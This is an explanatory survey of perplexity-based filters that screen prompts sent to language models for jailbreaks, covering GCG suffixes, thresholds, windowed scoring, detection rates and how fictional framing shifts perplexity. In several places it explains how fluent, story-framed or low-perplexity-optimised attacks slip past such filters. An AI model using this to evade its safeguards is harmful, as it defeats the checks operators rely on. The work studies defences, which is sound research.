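# Perplexity filtering against jailbreak prompts that use fictional stories or rare knowledge

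## What perplexity is and how a filter uses it

Perplexity filtering screens the prompts sent to a large language model. A program computes each prompt's perplexity, a measure of how improbable its text is, and blocks or flags the prompt if that figure exceeds a set limit. Researchers proposed the method in 2023 against machine-generated attacks that look like gibberish. Others have since tried it on attacks written in ordinary, fluent prose, which are harder to detect.

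Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt or conversation meant to get the answer anyway. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveys several dozen methods, but a filter that works on the text alone depends mainly on how the attack reads. An optimised suffix is a string, found by automated search, that the attacker appends to a request. The search selects for whatever makes the model comply, so the string usually reads as gibberish. A readable jailbreak uses fluent language, for instance a role-play or a hypothetical scenario. Fictional framing means placing a request inside a story, a role or an imagined situation. A multi-turn attack spans several messages in one conversation. Often the attacker has split a larger request into smaller questions, or sub-queries, each of which may look unremarkable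 by itself.

### Surprisal and perplexity

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. In English, most common words are single tokens, and longer or more unusual words are split into several. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and "of" very little.

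The same model can also score existing text. The program goes through the text from left to right and records the probability that the model gave to each actual next token. A token's surprisal is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, measured in nats. Surprisal is 0 for a token with probability 1, 0.69 nats for a probability of 0.5, and 11.5 nats for a probability of 1 in 100,000.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, one of the first papers on such filters, give the usual formula, which for a text of n tokens is:

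PPL = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | tokens before it) )

A model might give the five tokens after the opening "She poured the tea" the probabilities below. These figures are invented, and the calculation covers only these five tokens.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| and | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| then | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| added | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| some | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| milk | 0.25 | 1.39 |

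The surprisals of the five tokens add up to 6.91 nats, the average is 1.38, and the exponential of 1.38 is about 4. A perplexity of 4 corresponds to a choice among four equally likely tokens at every step. If the sentence instead ends in "gravel", which has a probability of 0.00001, the last surprisal rises to 11.51 nats and the average to 3.41. Changing that one token raises the perplexity to about 30, more than seven times its previous value.

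Averaging makes texts of different lengths comparable. The probability of the five-token string ending in "milk" is the product of its five token probabilities, 0.001. Five more tokens with the same probabilities would lower it to 0.000001, but the perplexity would stay at 4 because the longer text is no stranger than the shorter one. Averaging also dilutes the effect of a single unlikely token. If "gravel" appears in a fifty-token passage whose other tokens have an average surprisal of 1.38 nats, the passage's perplexity is about 4.9, only slightly higher than it would be with "milk".

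A perplexity score depends on the text, the model and, to some extent, how the calculation is run. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, warns that tokenisation directly affects the score, which makes scores from models with different tokenisers hard to compare. It also gives an example in which only the calculation method changes. A version of GPT-2 that can take in at most 1,024 tokens at a time is used to score a much longer set of Wikipedia articles. Cutting the text into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens gives a perplexity of 19.44, while letting the blocks overlap, so that most tokens have at least 512 others before them, gives 16.44. The separate blocks give a higher score because tokens near the start of a block have little context and are harder to predict. The same is true of the opening words of any prompt,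 and therefore of the whole of a very short one.

### From a score to a decision

The first step in setting up a filter is to choose a reference model, the language model that computes the perplexity. It can be the chatbot that the filter protects or a different model. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) had each of five chat models score its own prompts, whereas Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2, a small open model from 2019, throughout. The choice can depend on access, because scoring requires the probabilities inside the model. For that reason, *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests its perplexity filter on only one model, Llama-3-8B. An outsider who wants to protect a closed commercial model has to use a separate reference model.

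The filter then runs the incoming prompt through the reference model, computes the score and compares it with a threshold. Some filters leave out the exponential and compare the average surprisal instead. They flag the same prompts as long as the threshold is converted to the same scale. For example, a perplexity of 90 is an average surprisal of 4.5 nats. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) contains a toy version with a perplexity threshold of 90. Its four test prompts score 101.93, 40.52, 78.78 and 122.48, so the filter flags the first and the last.

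The threshold is hard to choose. The figure of 90 was chosen for convenience, and the paper recommends using the highest perplexity found in the training corpus. Jain and colleagues used the highest score among the prompts of AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests without any suffix. The work on verbal confidence uses the lowest threshold that lets every original, unattacked prompt through. All these rules depend on a maximum, so one garbled text in the calibration set raises the limit for everybody. They also transfer poorly from one kind of traffic to another. A limit based on tidy one-sentence requests will be too low for a user who pastes in program code or mathematics, both of which Alon and Kamfonas found among the harmless prompts with high scores.

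The system can refuse a prompt above the threshold, flag it for a human moderator, or pass it to a slower and more careful check. Jain and colleagues saw the most promise in the last option, with the filter as one part of a larger system. They suggest, for example, having another model paraphrase suspicious prompts, which tends to destroy a machine-made suffix but leave an honest question mostly intact. The choice of response also affects where to set the threshold, because an operator can tolerate many more false alarms if each one uses a second of computing time than if it leaves a customer without an answer.

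### Whole prompts and windows

Besides scoring the whole prompt, Jain and colleagues tried windowed perplexity, in which the filter splits the prompt into short consecutive stretches, scores each one, and compares the highest score with the threshold. *Broken-Token* (2025), a paper on a rival kind of filter, describes both versions as measures of a prompt's "normality", with the windowed version able to find trouble in one part of a prompt.

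Perplexity measured over a whole prompt can miss a short odd passage in a long ordinary text, but measuring it over smaller windows can reveal the passage. Suppose a 200-token prompt contains 190 tokens of a letter about a garden, with an average surprisal of 3 nats, and ten tokens of random characters, with an average of 8. The letter alone has a perplexity of about 20. Adding the random tokens raises it to about 26, a difference that would be lost in the normal variation between letters. A window that covers exactly the ten random tokens has a perplexity of about 2,980. Even if the random tokens are split evenly between two ten-token windows, both windows score about 245. If the same ten tokens were in a prompt of only forty tokens, the whole-prompt perplexity would be about 70, and the window would be less necessary.

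Scoring a prompt in windows makes false alarms more likely. An average over ten tokens varies more than an average over 200, because a single surname or misspelling counts twenty times as much. A long prompt also contains many windows, and any one of them can trip the filter. If each window of a harmless prompt had a 1 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a prompt of twenty windows would be flagged about 18 per cent of the time. A windowed filter therefore needs a separate, usually higher, threshold. Jain and colleagues used ten-token windows and set the threshold at the highest score of any window in the AdvBench prompts.

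### Three rates

A filter's detection rate is the share of attack prompts it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of legitimate prompts it flags. Some papers instead report the share of prompts that pass, as Jain and colleagues do. A pass rate of 94 per cent for legitimate prompts is a false positive rate of 6 per cent.

Both rates fall as the threshold rises. The following table groups 1,000 honest prompts and 100 attack prompts, all invented, by perplexity.

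| Perplexity | Honest prompts | Attack prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 400 | 5 |
| 20 to 50 | 350 | 15 |
| 50 to 100 | 170 | 25 |
| 100 to 200 | 60 | 30 |
| Above 200 | 20 | 25 |

The attacks tend to score higher, but the two groups overlap in every row. With the threshold at 200, the filter flags 25 of the 100 attacks and 20 of the 1,000 honest prompts, a detection rate of 25 per cent and a false positive rate of 2 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 100 raises these rates to 55 and 8 per cent. At 50 they are 80 and 25 per cent, and at 20 they are 95 and 60 per cent. No threshold gives both a high detection rate and a low false positive rate, because many attacks and honest prompts have similar scores.

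According to Alon and Kamfonas, how strict a filter should be depends on the harm of releasing a forbidden answer compared with that of refusing a legitimate question, on the mix of languages, symbols and mathematics in the traffic, and on the strength of the model's other defences. When they tuned their own detector, they gave more weight to catching attacks than to letting honest prompts through.

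If attack prompts all score far above honest ones, some threshold separates them perfectly. If the two distributions coincide, the detection rate equals the false positive rate at every threshold, and the filter does no better than flagging the same share of prompts at random. If attacks score lower than honest prompts, it does worse than random. A filter can detect 100 per cent of attacks by flagging every prompt, so a detection rate is of little use without the false positive rate.

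The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain a harmful answer. Yi and colleagues point out that researchers have no common standard for judging the answers. Some count every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, including replies that neither refuse nor help. Others ask a second language model to rate the reply. A high detection rate may not lower the success rate by much. Suppose that 40 of 100 attacks succeed against an unprotected model, and that a filter then blocks 50 of the 100. If 40 of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway, the success rate drops only from 40 to 30 per cent. Alon and Kamfonas avoided this issue by classifying prompts by their intention, because they considered a malicious user worth finding even when the attempt fails.

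### Improbable text and harmful text

Perplexity doesn't measure what a text is about or what a reader could do with it. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2026), compares a plain sentence about three people standing on a sidewalk with the same twelve words in scrambled order. A language model gives the scrambled version a far lower probability, and so a higher perplexity, though it is just as harmless. A short, grammatical request for something dangerous can also have an ordinary perplexity. Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of harmful requests, so their filter lets every one of those requests through by design. The chat model's safety training is supposed to make it refuse them, and the filter is supposed to catch the extra text an attacker adds to defeat that training.

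Perplexity filtering works only if the attack technique itself makes the text improbable. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of several jailbreak defences, states the premise that attack prompts lie in a high-perplexity tail, apart from normal traffic. This is a reasonable expectation for optimised suffixes, because the search that produces them does not need to keep them grammatical. It is much less obvious for readable jailbreaks. A story can contain invented names and unexpected turns, which raise its average surprisal, but also much familiar narrative prose, which lowers it. Rare knowledge, meaning names, terms and facts that seldom occur in a model's training text, may add two or three very improbable tokens to an otherwise routine question. Novelists and specialists write such prompts every day for legitimate reasons, so a filter has to be judged against their prompts as well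 as against small talk. It is unclear whether a story or a rare fact makes an attack improbable enough to stand out from them.

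## The first detectors, built in 2023 against machine-made suffixes

Researchers first built perplexity filters for chat models in response to a single attack. In 2023 Andy Zou and three colleagues released Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a program that searches for an optimised suffix. The search requires access to a model's internals, but the suffixes often work on closed commercial chatbots too. They look unlike anything a person would type, and by the end of the year two teams, Alon and Kamfonas, and Jain and colleagues, had tested detectors that exploit this.

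Both papers used GPT-2 and chat models of six or seven billion parameters, which far stronger models have since replaced. By 2025, *Broken-Token* counted perplexity filters among the "classical approaches". The two designs still matter because later researchers copied them, and both papers contain early evidence about which prompts such a filter misclassifies.

### How suffixes and ordinary prompts scored

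Alon and Kamfonas ran the published GCG code against Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, for 50 hours on one graphics processor. From 67 harmful objectives they obtained 1,407 prompts, each a plain request followed by a suffix. Some of these were not working attacks because they still carried the search's starting placeholder, twenty exclamation marks, which had no effect in their tests. These prompts had a perplexity below 18 under GPT-2, presumably because a repeated character is easy to predict. All the real attacks scored above 200, and nearly 90 per cent of the examples scored above 1,000.

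The authors compared these with 79 human-written jailbreaks from a public collection of prompts reported to work against GPT-4, and with about 175,000 honest prompts from seven datasets. Two thirds of the honest prompts came from Tapir, a large set of instructions for training models. The others included science and reasoning problems, reading-comprehension passages, requests about Python code, and 6,994 messages people had sent to GPT-4.

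Honest prompts in correct English mostly had low perplexity, but some other honest prompts had perplexity ten times higher than the attacks. These were often single words or short phrases from a conversation, especially if they contained foreign words, mathematics, program code, misspellings or unusual symbols. Some one-word messages, such as "yes", "continue" and "thanks", had no perplexity because the calculation needs at least one earlier token to predict the next. Alon and Kamfonas remarked that these messages make little sense without the rest of the conversation.

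To compare detectors, they used the F2 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms in one figure and gives a missed attack four times the weight of a false alarm:

F2 = 5 × caught / (5 × caught + 4 × missed + false alarms)

A perfect detector scores 100 per cent on this measure. The best plain threshold was 997, so the paper reports results for 1,000 and, for comparison, 400.

| Detector | F2, all attacks | F2, without the human-written attacks |
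|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Classifier using perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The F2 scores also give a rough estimate of the false alarms. The test set contained 359 real suffix attacks, 23 human-written attacks and about 26,000 harmless prompts. If none of the human-written attacks reached either threshold, the lower threshold of 400 caught nearly all the suffix attacks and flagged 230 to 270 harmless prompts, about 1 per cent. The higher threshold of 1,000 missed 15 to 35 suffix attacks and flagged 20 to 90 harmless prompts, at most about 0.3 per cent.

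Because honest prompts outnumbered attacks by nearly seventy to one, even those low rates meant that about two in every five prompts flagged at the limit of 400 were honest. The mix of data probably also made the filter look better than it was. Thousands of the honest prompts were a fixed instruction followed by a tidy passage of English, and only 4 per cent were messages from real conversations, where the short high-scoring phrases occur. Alon and Kamfonas wished for data closer to real use.

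### Adding the length of the prompt

The harmless prompts with very high perplexity were mostly short, whereas a suffix attack is always fairly long because it adds a long string to a complete request. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on a prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens.

They used LightGBM, a program that builds a series of small decision trees. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests, such as whether the perplexity is above one value and the length above another, and each new tree corrects the earlier trees' errors. The trees' outputs add up to a score. They trained the classifier on half of the attacks and 70 per cent of the ordinary prompts, chose the cut-off that gave the best F2 score on a separate validation set, and then ran the classifier on the test set.

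Suppose someone types "merci bcp!!" and GPT-2 gives it a perplexity of 4,000. A plain threshold of 1,000 flags the message. The classifier can let it through, because four or five tokens are too few to hold a request and a suffix. A sixty-token prompt with a perplexity of 1,500 is much more suspicious despite its lower score, since ordinary English rarely stays that improbable for sixty tokens. A long passage in a language that GPT-2 predicts poorly could still be flagged by mistake, because it would be both long and improbable.

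The classifier caught 355 of the 359 real suffix attacks, a detection rate of 98.9 per cent. Its two F2 scores are consistent with one false alarm among the roughly 26,000 benign prompts. Using length removed nearly all the false alarms in this test and kept the detection rate close to that of the lower threshold.

The classifier caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, a failure Alon and Kamfonas listed among their main findings. They wrote that every missed attack was human-written, though their table also shows the four missed machine-made ones. The human-written jailbreaks had perplexities similar to regular text, and on a plot of perplexity against length they lay among the harmless prompts. The training data had included about forty such jailbreaks, but perplexity and length did not set them apart.

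A detector that caught 10 per cent of such prompts would still miss all 23 in the sample about one time in eleven. The result therefore rules out a good detection rate, but not a low one above zero. It also fits a limit the authors had stated in advance, that their proposal would not be relevant to an attack whose perplexity matched that of human text.

The results for machine-made attacks are also limited because the researchers used only GPT-2 as the reference model and ran GCG with its default settings. They noted that a longer search could produce suffixes with a different range of scores.

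### Filters that use the chat model's own probabilities

Researchers had spent a decade defending image classifiers against manipulated pictures. Jain and colleagues asked more broadly which of the standard defences would carry over to language models. Detection had a discouraging record, since attackers had broken the detectors for images even when they could not see the detectors' internals.

Text proved harder to manipulate than images. An image attack can succeed after a single step of calculation, while GCG needs thousands of model evaluations because it must choose among separate tokens and can't make slight adjustments as it could with pixels. Jain and colleagues estimated that attacking text takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacking images. They argued that a defence is worth having if it increases the computation needed, even if an attacker with unlimited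 resources and full knowledge of the system could defeat it.

Their attack prompts had 20-token suffixes that GCG had optimised on two of the chat models, Vicuna and Guanaco. They ran the whole-prompt filter and the windowed filter on these prompts, using five models to score them. To count false alarms, they ran the same filters on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat models' answer quality. All figures in the table are percentages.

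| Chat model | Attacks that succeed without a filter | Attacks flagged, whole prompt | Attacks flagged, windows | Ordinary instructions flagged, whole prompt | Ordinary instructions flagged, windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79 | 100 | 100 | 11.1 | 14.8 |
| Falcon-7B | 70 | 100 | 100 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Guanaco-7B | 96 | 100 | 100 | 5.7 | 16.2 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 4 | 99 | 100 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
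| MPT-7B | 12 | 100 | 100 | 7.6 | 7.1 |
| Average | 52 | 100 | 100 | 6.3 | 8.9 |

The filters caught almost every suffix. This made little difference on ChatGLM and MPT, where most of the attacks would have failed anyway, but Vicuna, Falcon and Guanaco would have answered most of the flagged prompts.

The false positive rate varied much more. Vicuna's whole-prompt filter flagged four times as many ordinary instructions as Falcon's, although both applied the same rule to the same text. The windowed filter flagged nearly three times as many instructions as the whole-prompt filter on Guanaco, but fewer on ChatGLM. An operator who changes the reference model therefore has to measure the false positive rate again. Jain and colleagues put the overall rate at about one prompt in ten, rounding the averages up, and judged that rejecting so many legitimate queries would be untenable.

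These rates are well above the estimates for the plain thresholds on GPT-2, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the experiments used different reference models, honest prompts and thresholds. One likely reason for the gap is that Jain and colleagues set their limit at the maximum for one-sentence requests in plain English, which is lower than the cut-off that best separates honest prompts from gibberish.

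When the group also optimised its attacks for low perplexity, most of them passed the plain filter and about 20 per cent passed the windowed one. The group attributed the filters' relative success to the weakness of the search programs then available, and said this might or might not last.

### A threshold taken from plain harmful requests

Jain and colleagues set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench. The filter therefore passes any prompt with perplexity at or below that threshold, whatever the request.

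This rule uses harmful requests only as samples of plain English. A calibration set of five gardening requests with perplexities of 18, 25, 31, 40 and 55 would give a threshold of 55. Five dangerous requests with the same scores would give the same threshold, so the filter would let exactly the same prompts through.

The rule is even more lenient towards long prose, because a one-sentence request has a high perplexity for how fluent it is. Suppose that the first five tokens of any fluent prompt average 6 nats of surprisal, because they have little context, and that all later tokens average 3. A 15-token request then averages 4 nats, which is a perplexity of about 55. A 300-token story in equally fluent prose averages 3.05 nats, a perplexity of about 21. With the threshold at 55, the story's later tokens would have to be about 2.6 times less probable on average for the filter to flag it.

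The windowed filter removes most of this advantage, because the fluent middle of a story cannot offset the high perplexity of an odd passage elsewhere. But a story still passes if all its windows are as fluent as those in AdvBench.

On average, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3 per cent of the everyday instructions and none of the plain harmful requests. It would do worse than chance as a test for harmful wording, but its designers meant it only to catch suffixes and relied on the chat model to refuse plain requests. A readable jailbreak can overcome the chat model's refusal, and the filter misses it because the text is fluent.

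*SafeAligner* (2024), which proposes a different defence, compares itself with a perplexity filter that combines the two 2023 designs. The filter uses GPT-2 as the reference model, as Alon and Kamfonas did, and takes the AdvBench maximum as the threshold. *SafeAligner* credits the filter to Alon and Kamfonas but omits their classifier, which also considers length. "PPL" in a results table can therefore refer to a filter that neither original paper tested, and its failure on a fluent attack may be due as much to its calibration as to perplexity itself.

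### A further check for flagged prompts

Because of these false alarms, Jain and colleagues advised sending flagged prompts to a further check, such as paraphrasing, instead of rejecting them. They also suggested using the flags to help identify malicious users. They tested paraphrasing separately, with ChatGPT rewriting each prompt before it reached the chat model.

Paraphrasing the prompts removed most of the suffixes' effect on two of the three models tested. On Vicuna the attack success rate fell from 79 to 5 per cent, the same as for requests with no suffix. On Guanaco it fell from 96 to 33 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for requests with no suffix. On Alpaca it fell only from 96 to 88 per cent, but that model answered 95 per cent of harmful requests even without a suffix. Paraphrasing can restore a chat model's normal refusals, but it offers little protection if the model seldom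 refuses. ChatGPT sometimes declined to paraphrase a harmful prompt, which also helped the defence.

If the system paraphrased every prompt, ordinary users would notice worse answers. Paraphrasing lowered performance on AlpacaEval by roughly 10 to 15 per cent, partly because ChatGPT occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewriting it. With a filter in front, the system would paraphrase only the flagged prompts. If the filter flags 6.3 per cent of harmless prompts and the answers to those are 15 per cent worse, the average loss across all harmless prompts is below 1 per cent.

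Sending only flagged prompts to a second check makes false alarms less harmful, but it does not help with attacks that the filter misses. A fluent request below the perplexity threshold goes straight to the chat model, even if the second check might have recognised it as an attack. An operator could lower the threshold to send more prompts to the second check, and the extra work would depend on how many honest prompts fall between the old threshold and the new one.

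### The high-perplexity tail

Both designs assume that attack text has a high perplexity that benign text seldom reaches. A windowed filter applies the same assumption to the least probable stretch of each prompt. The LightGBM classifier relaxes the assumption somewhat by allowing short benign prompts to have high perplexity, but it still relies on attacks being improbable for their length.

Alon and Kamfonas's results support the assumption for GCG suffixes but contradict it for the human-written jailbreaks. The support is weaker for harmless prompts, some of which had perplexity as high as gibberish.

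The suffix that defeats the safety training in a GCG prompt also looks strange. Human attackers usually write readable prompts instead. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) separates attacks found by optimisation from those that exploit gaps in safety training and those that use a persona or social pressure. It describes the optimised attacks as tending towards gibberish and the others as readable text. It also raises the question of whether better resistance to one kind improves resistance to the others. There is little reason to expect this from a perplexity filter, because it reacts to the strange text that optimisation produces as a by-product.

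Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) likewise expects a perplexity filter to work only on attack text that people cannot interpret, and warns that ordinary code, web addresses and mathematics may trigger it. *Breaking the Assumptions*, which tested fluent role-play and hypothetical prompts, attributes the filter's poor result to deployment rather than design. That is a fair assessment of the 2023 detectors, whose designers had stated their intended use. An operator who installs one against fictional framing assumes that it will work on human-written attacks, but the original experiments had already found that it performed poorly on them.

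### What later detectors kept

*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, a later paper, describes a method that checks each token for attack text instead of giving the whole prompt a single verdict. The method uses each token's probability and information about its context. It can show where an optimised suffix lies, but it still depends on the suffix being hard to predict.

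The older approach is also still available in software. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, part of the documentation for the NeMo Guardrails library, describes two checks that use GPT-2-large, a bigger version of the model from 2019. One check, for prompts of more than 20 words, computes the perplexity of the beginning and the end separately and flags the prompt if either exceeds 1,845.65. Like the windowed filter, it keeps a long ordinary text from averaging out the high perplexity of a short string of gibberish.

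NVIDIA set this limit at the second-lowest score among 50 GCG prompts, whereas the AdvBench rule uses the highest score among prompts without a suffix. The check catches 49 of the 50 attacks, with a false positive rate of 0.04 per cent. The count of 49 follows from setting the limit on those same 50 prompts, so it does not show how well the check would work on new suffixes. The false positive rate is more informative, but it applies to English prompts, and NVIDIA expects significantly more false alarms on code and other languages.

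The other check reverses the assumption of 2023. It divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags the prompt if the result is above 89.79. A prompt with a length of 1,800 and a perplexity of 20 scores 90, just over the limit. A prompt of the same length with a perplexity of 1,000 scores 1.8 and passes. The check flags long, fluent text, which is where Alon and Kamfonas had found their human-written jailbreaks, and ignores most gibberish.

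NVIDIA reports that its detector catches 31.19 per cent of the jailbreaks in a mixed collection and flags 7.44 per cent of the other prompts. This is better than chance, but it misses more than two thirds of the attacks. The highest score in the collection, 3,418, came from a prompt that was not a jailbreak, while the highest score for a jailbreak was 1,381. NVIDIA's staff reviewed the false alarms and found some wrongly labelled examples and many prompts that resembled system instructions, the long, carefully worded directions that developers give to a chat model.

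## When fiction raises perplexity and when it lowers it

A story can raise or lower a prompt's perplexity. Researchers have measured several of these effects, mostly in studies unrelated to jailbreaks. The most tightly controlled experiment compares coherent stories with nearly identical ones that contradict themselves.

### Stories that contradict themselves

*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) uses 18 pairs of short stories that psychologists wrote to study how people read. The two versions of each story are identical except for one passage, which fits a later target sentence in one version and conflicts with it in the other. In one pair, Tim puts on old faded jeans before going out, which is odd only if the story has already said that he is going to a formal restaurant.

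The stories contain two kinds of conflict. In a trait-behaviour conflict, a character acts against a known trait, as when Mary, a vegetarian, orders a cheeseburger. In an event-setting conflict, an event does not fit the scene, as when Tim chooses jeans in a restaurant. The second kind appears in the perplexity table as a violation of world knowledge, because noticing it requires knowing how restaurants work.

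The researchers computed perplexity only over the target sentence, given the story before it. Since both versions use the same sentence, its length and vocabulary can't explain a difference in perplexity. These are the means for the original 18 pairs.

| Reference model | Trait-behaviour, coherent | Trait-behaviour, incoherent | World knowledge, coherent | World knowledge, incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
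| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12.1 | 22.3 | 39.8 | 84.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.5 | 11.3 | 22.1 | 35.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6.3 | 11.7 | 16.0 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2 | 9.3 | 16.4 | 25.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.1 | 13.3 | 14.5 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.7 | 16.8 | 23.7 | 49.8 |

The contradiction raised mean perplexity in all twelve comparisons, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. A doubling corresponds to an extra 0.69 nats of surprisal per token. Some of the means are imprecise. For example, the paper reports one as 84.3 ± 21.7, based on at most ten stories.

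De Langis and colleagues conclude that the models react more strongly to event-setting conflicts than to trait-behaviour conflicts. On R1-Distill-Llama-8B, event-setting conflicts raised perplexity by 44.6 points and trait-behaviour conflicts raised it by 10.1. But perplexity is the exponential of average surprisal, so the same added surprisal raises it by more points when it starts higher. As ratios, the increases on that model were 2.1 and 1.8, and on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-72B the trait-behaviour conflicts had the larger ratio. The perplexity table is therefore weak evidence for the paper's conclusion, although a separate test of the models' internal activity also supported it.

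The differences between the coherent stories matter more for a filter. On all six models, the coherent sentences in the world-knowledge group had a higher mean than the incoherent sentences in the trait-behaviour group. On Llama-3.1-70B, the means were 16.0 and 11.7. A single threshold would therefore tend to flag the coherent world-knowledge sentences first, even though only the trait-behaviour sentences contain a contradiction.

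The researchers could isolate the effect because, unlike a filter, they had both versions of every story and knew which sentence to score. Even with these advantages, perplexity separated coherent from incoherent stories with only 69 to 88 per cent accuracy, depending on the model. Asking the models to judge coherence directly was less accurate for five of the six.

The effect may also be weaker on GPT-2, which several of the filters use. Mao, Majumder and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Neural Story Generation by Targeted Common Sense Grounding*, tested whether a version with 117 million parameters assigned lower perplexity to the sensible ending of a short story than to a spurious one. It did so 58.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

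The Mary experiment compares coherent and incoherent versions of fictional stories, so it doesn't measure the effect of fictional framing. That would require comparing a plain request with the same request inside a story. A role-play that keeps to its own rules resembles the coherent versions more than the incoherent ones. De Langis and colleagues also warn that the models may have reacted to unexpectedness in general, which can't be separated from incoherence in these stories.

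### Perplexity by genre

Comparing genres might show whether fiction as a whole is unusually hard to predict. The *Paloma* (2023) benchmark measures how well a language model predicts text from many narrow domains, such as Wikipedia articles about visual arts. *xLSTM* (2024), which proposes a new model design, lists scores for 571 of these domains. The following figures are for its comparison model, a Llama-type model with 1.4 billion parameters.

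| Domain | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Reuters news | 10.7 |
| Wikipedia, Dolma collection | 10.9 |
| Books, RedPajama collection | 12.9 |
| Books, Dolma collection | 13.0 |
| Reddit, personal finance | 18.6 |
| Reddit, books | 21.1 |
| Reddit, the fantasy series *A Song of Ice and Fire* | 25.3 |
| Reddit, Dungeons & Dragons | 28.2 |
| Reddit, the video game Path of Exile | 40.5 |

None of the domains is labeled "fiction". The closest are the two collections of books, which score only slightly higher than news and Wikipedia. Long, edited prose seems fairly predictable whether or not it tells a story, though novels alone could score differently.

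The Reddit forums allow a closer comparison because people write on all of them in a similar casual style. The forums about invented worlds had higher perplexity than the one about personal finance. Their users discuss fiction and games instead of telling stories, but their messages contain many of the same invented names. Abbreviations and game statistics probably contribute too, especially on the Path of Exile forum.

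Genre is only one influence on perplexity, and often not the largest. On the same Llama-type model, Wikipedia text scored 10.9 in the Dolma collection and 4.6 in RedPajama. Tweets scored 118.6 in one set and 347.0 in another, which contains African American English. *Paloma* reports an extreme gap that subject matter can't explain, in which one model had a perplexity of 391,171 on academic papers in one collection and 14 on an overlapping set of papers in another.

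*xLSTM* also scored text in sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, far longer than most prompts, so an operator should not expect a short question about Dungeons & Dragons to score 28.

### How a story raises the score

An invented name raises perplexity most at its first mention. Suppose a tokeniser splits the name "Velimaund" into four pieces, and the reference model gives them a total surprisal of 27 nats the first time. After that, the model can predict most of the name from the earlier text, and the total might fall to 3.5 nats per mention. The average per piece is then 6.8 nats after one mention and 1.9 nats after six. If a short text introduces several characters and uses each name only once, every name keeps its high first-mention average.

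Unexpected events raise the surprisal of the words that describe them. In the Mary experiment, the perplexity of the sentence describing the unexpected event roughly doubled on several models. The increase need not last, because the event becomes part of the context for the next sentence. For example, once Mary has ordered the cheeseburger, her eating it is no longer surprising.

A sudden change from narrative to request can have a similar effect. *Children's English Reading Story Generation via Supervised Fine-Tuning of Compact LLMs* (Shen, Gilda and colleagues, 2026) describes three small models trained to write stories for reading lessons, with GPT-2 used to measure the stories' perplexity. One training method, which added simulated reading errors to the input, produced unusually high scores. Mean perplexity was 31.7 for the Granite model and 31.3 for Apertus, compared with 24.9 and 16.5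 after ordinary fine-tuning.

Shen and colleagues read the high-scoring stories and found two likely causes of the high scores. Some stories were very short. In others, the model had finished a short story and then added unrelated material, which abruptly changed the genre. They did not test the two causes separately.

A prompt that tells a story and then gives an instruction contains a similar break. After "The baker locked the shop and walked home", more narrative is likely, so a model assigns the word "List" a low probability. If the instruction continues "five kinds of flour", the last word is easier to predict because the story was about a baker. The break therefore causes a brief peak in perplexity, which is smaller when the request fits the story's subject. The peak might be higher with GPT-2 than with a chat model, whose training includes many prompts that end in an instruction.

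### How a story lowers the score

A model trained on many stories can easily predict stock plots and familiar phrasing. Mao and colleagues measured this with stories that people had posted on Reddit in response to writing prompts. The original GPT-2 had a perplexity of 35.6 on the test stories. This fell to 29.1 after further training on more than 10,000 free books, and to 20.8 after additional training on similar Reddit stories. Because the test stories stayed the same, the drop came from the model's greater familiarity with fiction.

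A premise also makes the story that follows it more predictable. In a second test, Mao and colleagues used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of each of 1,000 stories after the writing prompt its author had answered and after each of nine random prompts. Perplexity was lowest after the original prompt for 49.8 per cent of the stories, against 10 per cent expected by chance. After GPT-2 was trained further on books and Reddit stories, the share rose to 80.6 per cent.

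A long, fluent story therefore lowers the average in two ways. It adds many predictable tokens, which dilute the improbable ones, and it provides context that can make the remaining words less surprising. For example, the word "gulls" might have a probability of 0.0002 (a surprisal of 8.5 nats) in a question with no text before it, but 0.05 (3.0 nats) after a page about a harbour.

Text written by a language model tends to be predictable for a different reason. The program generating it usually favours probable tokens and may exclude the least probable ones. Shen and colleagues used a common setting that keeps the most probable tokens at each step until their probabilities add up to 0.9 and discards the rest.

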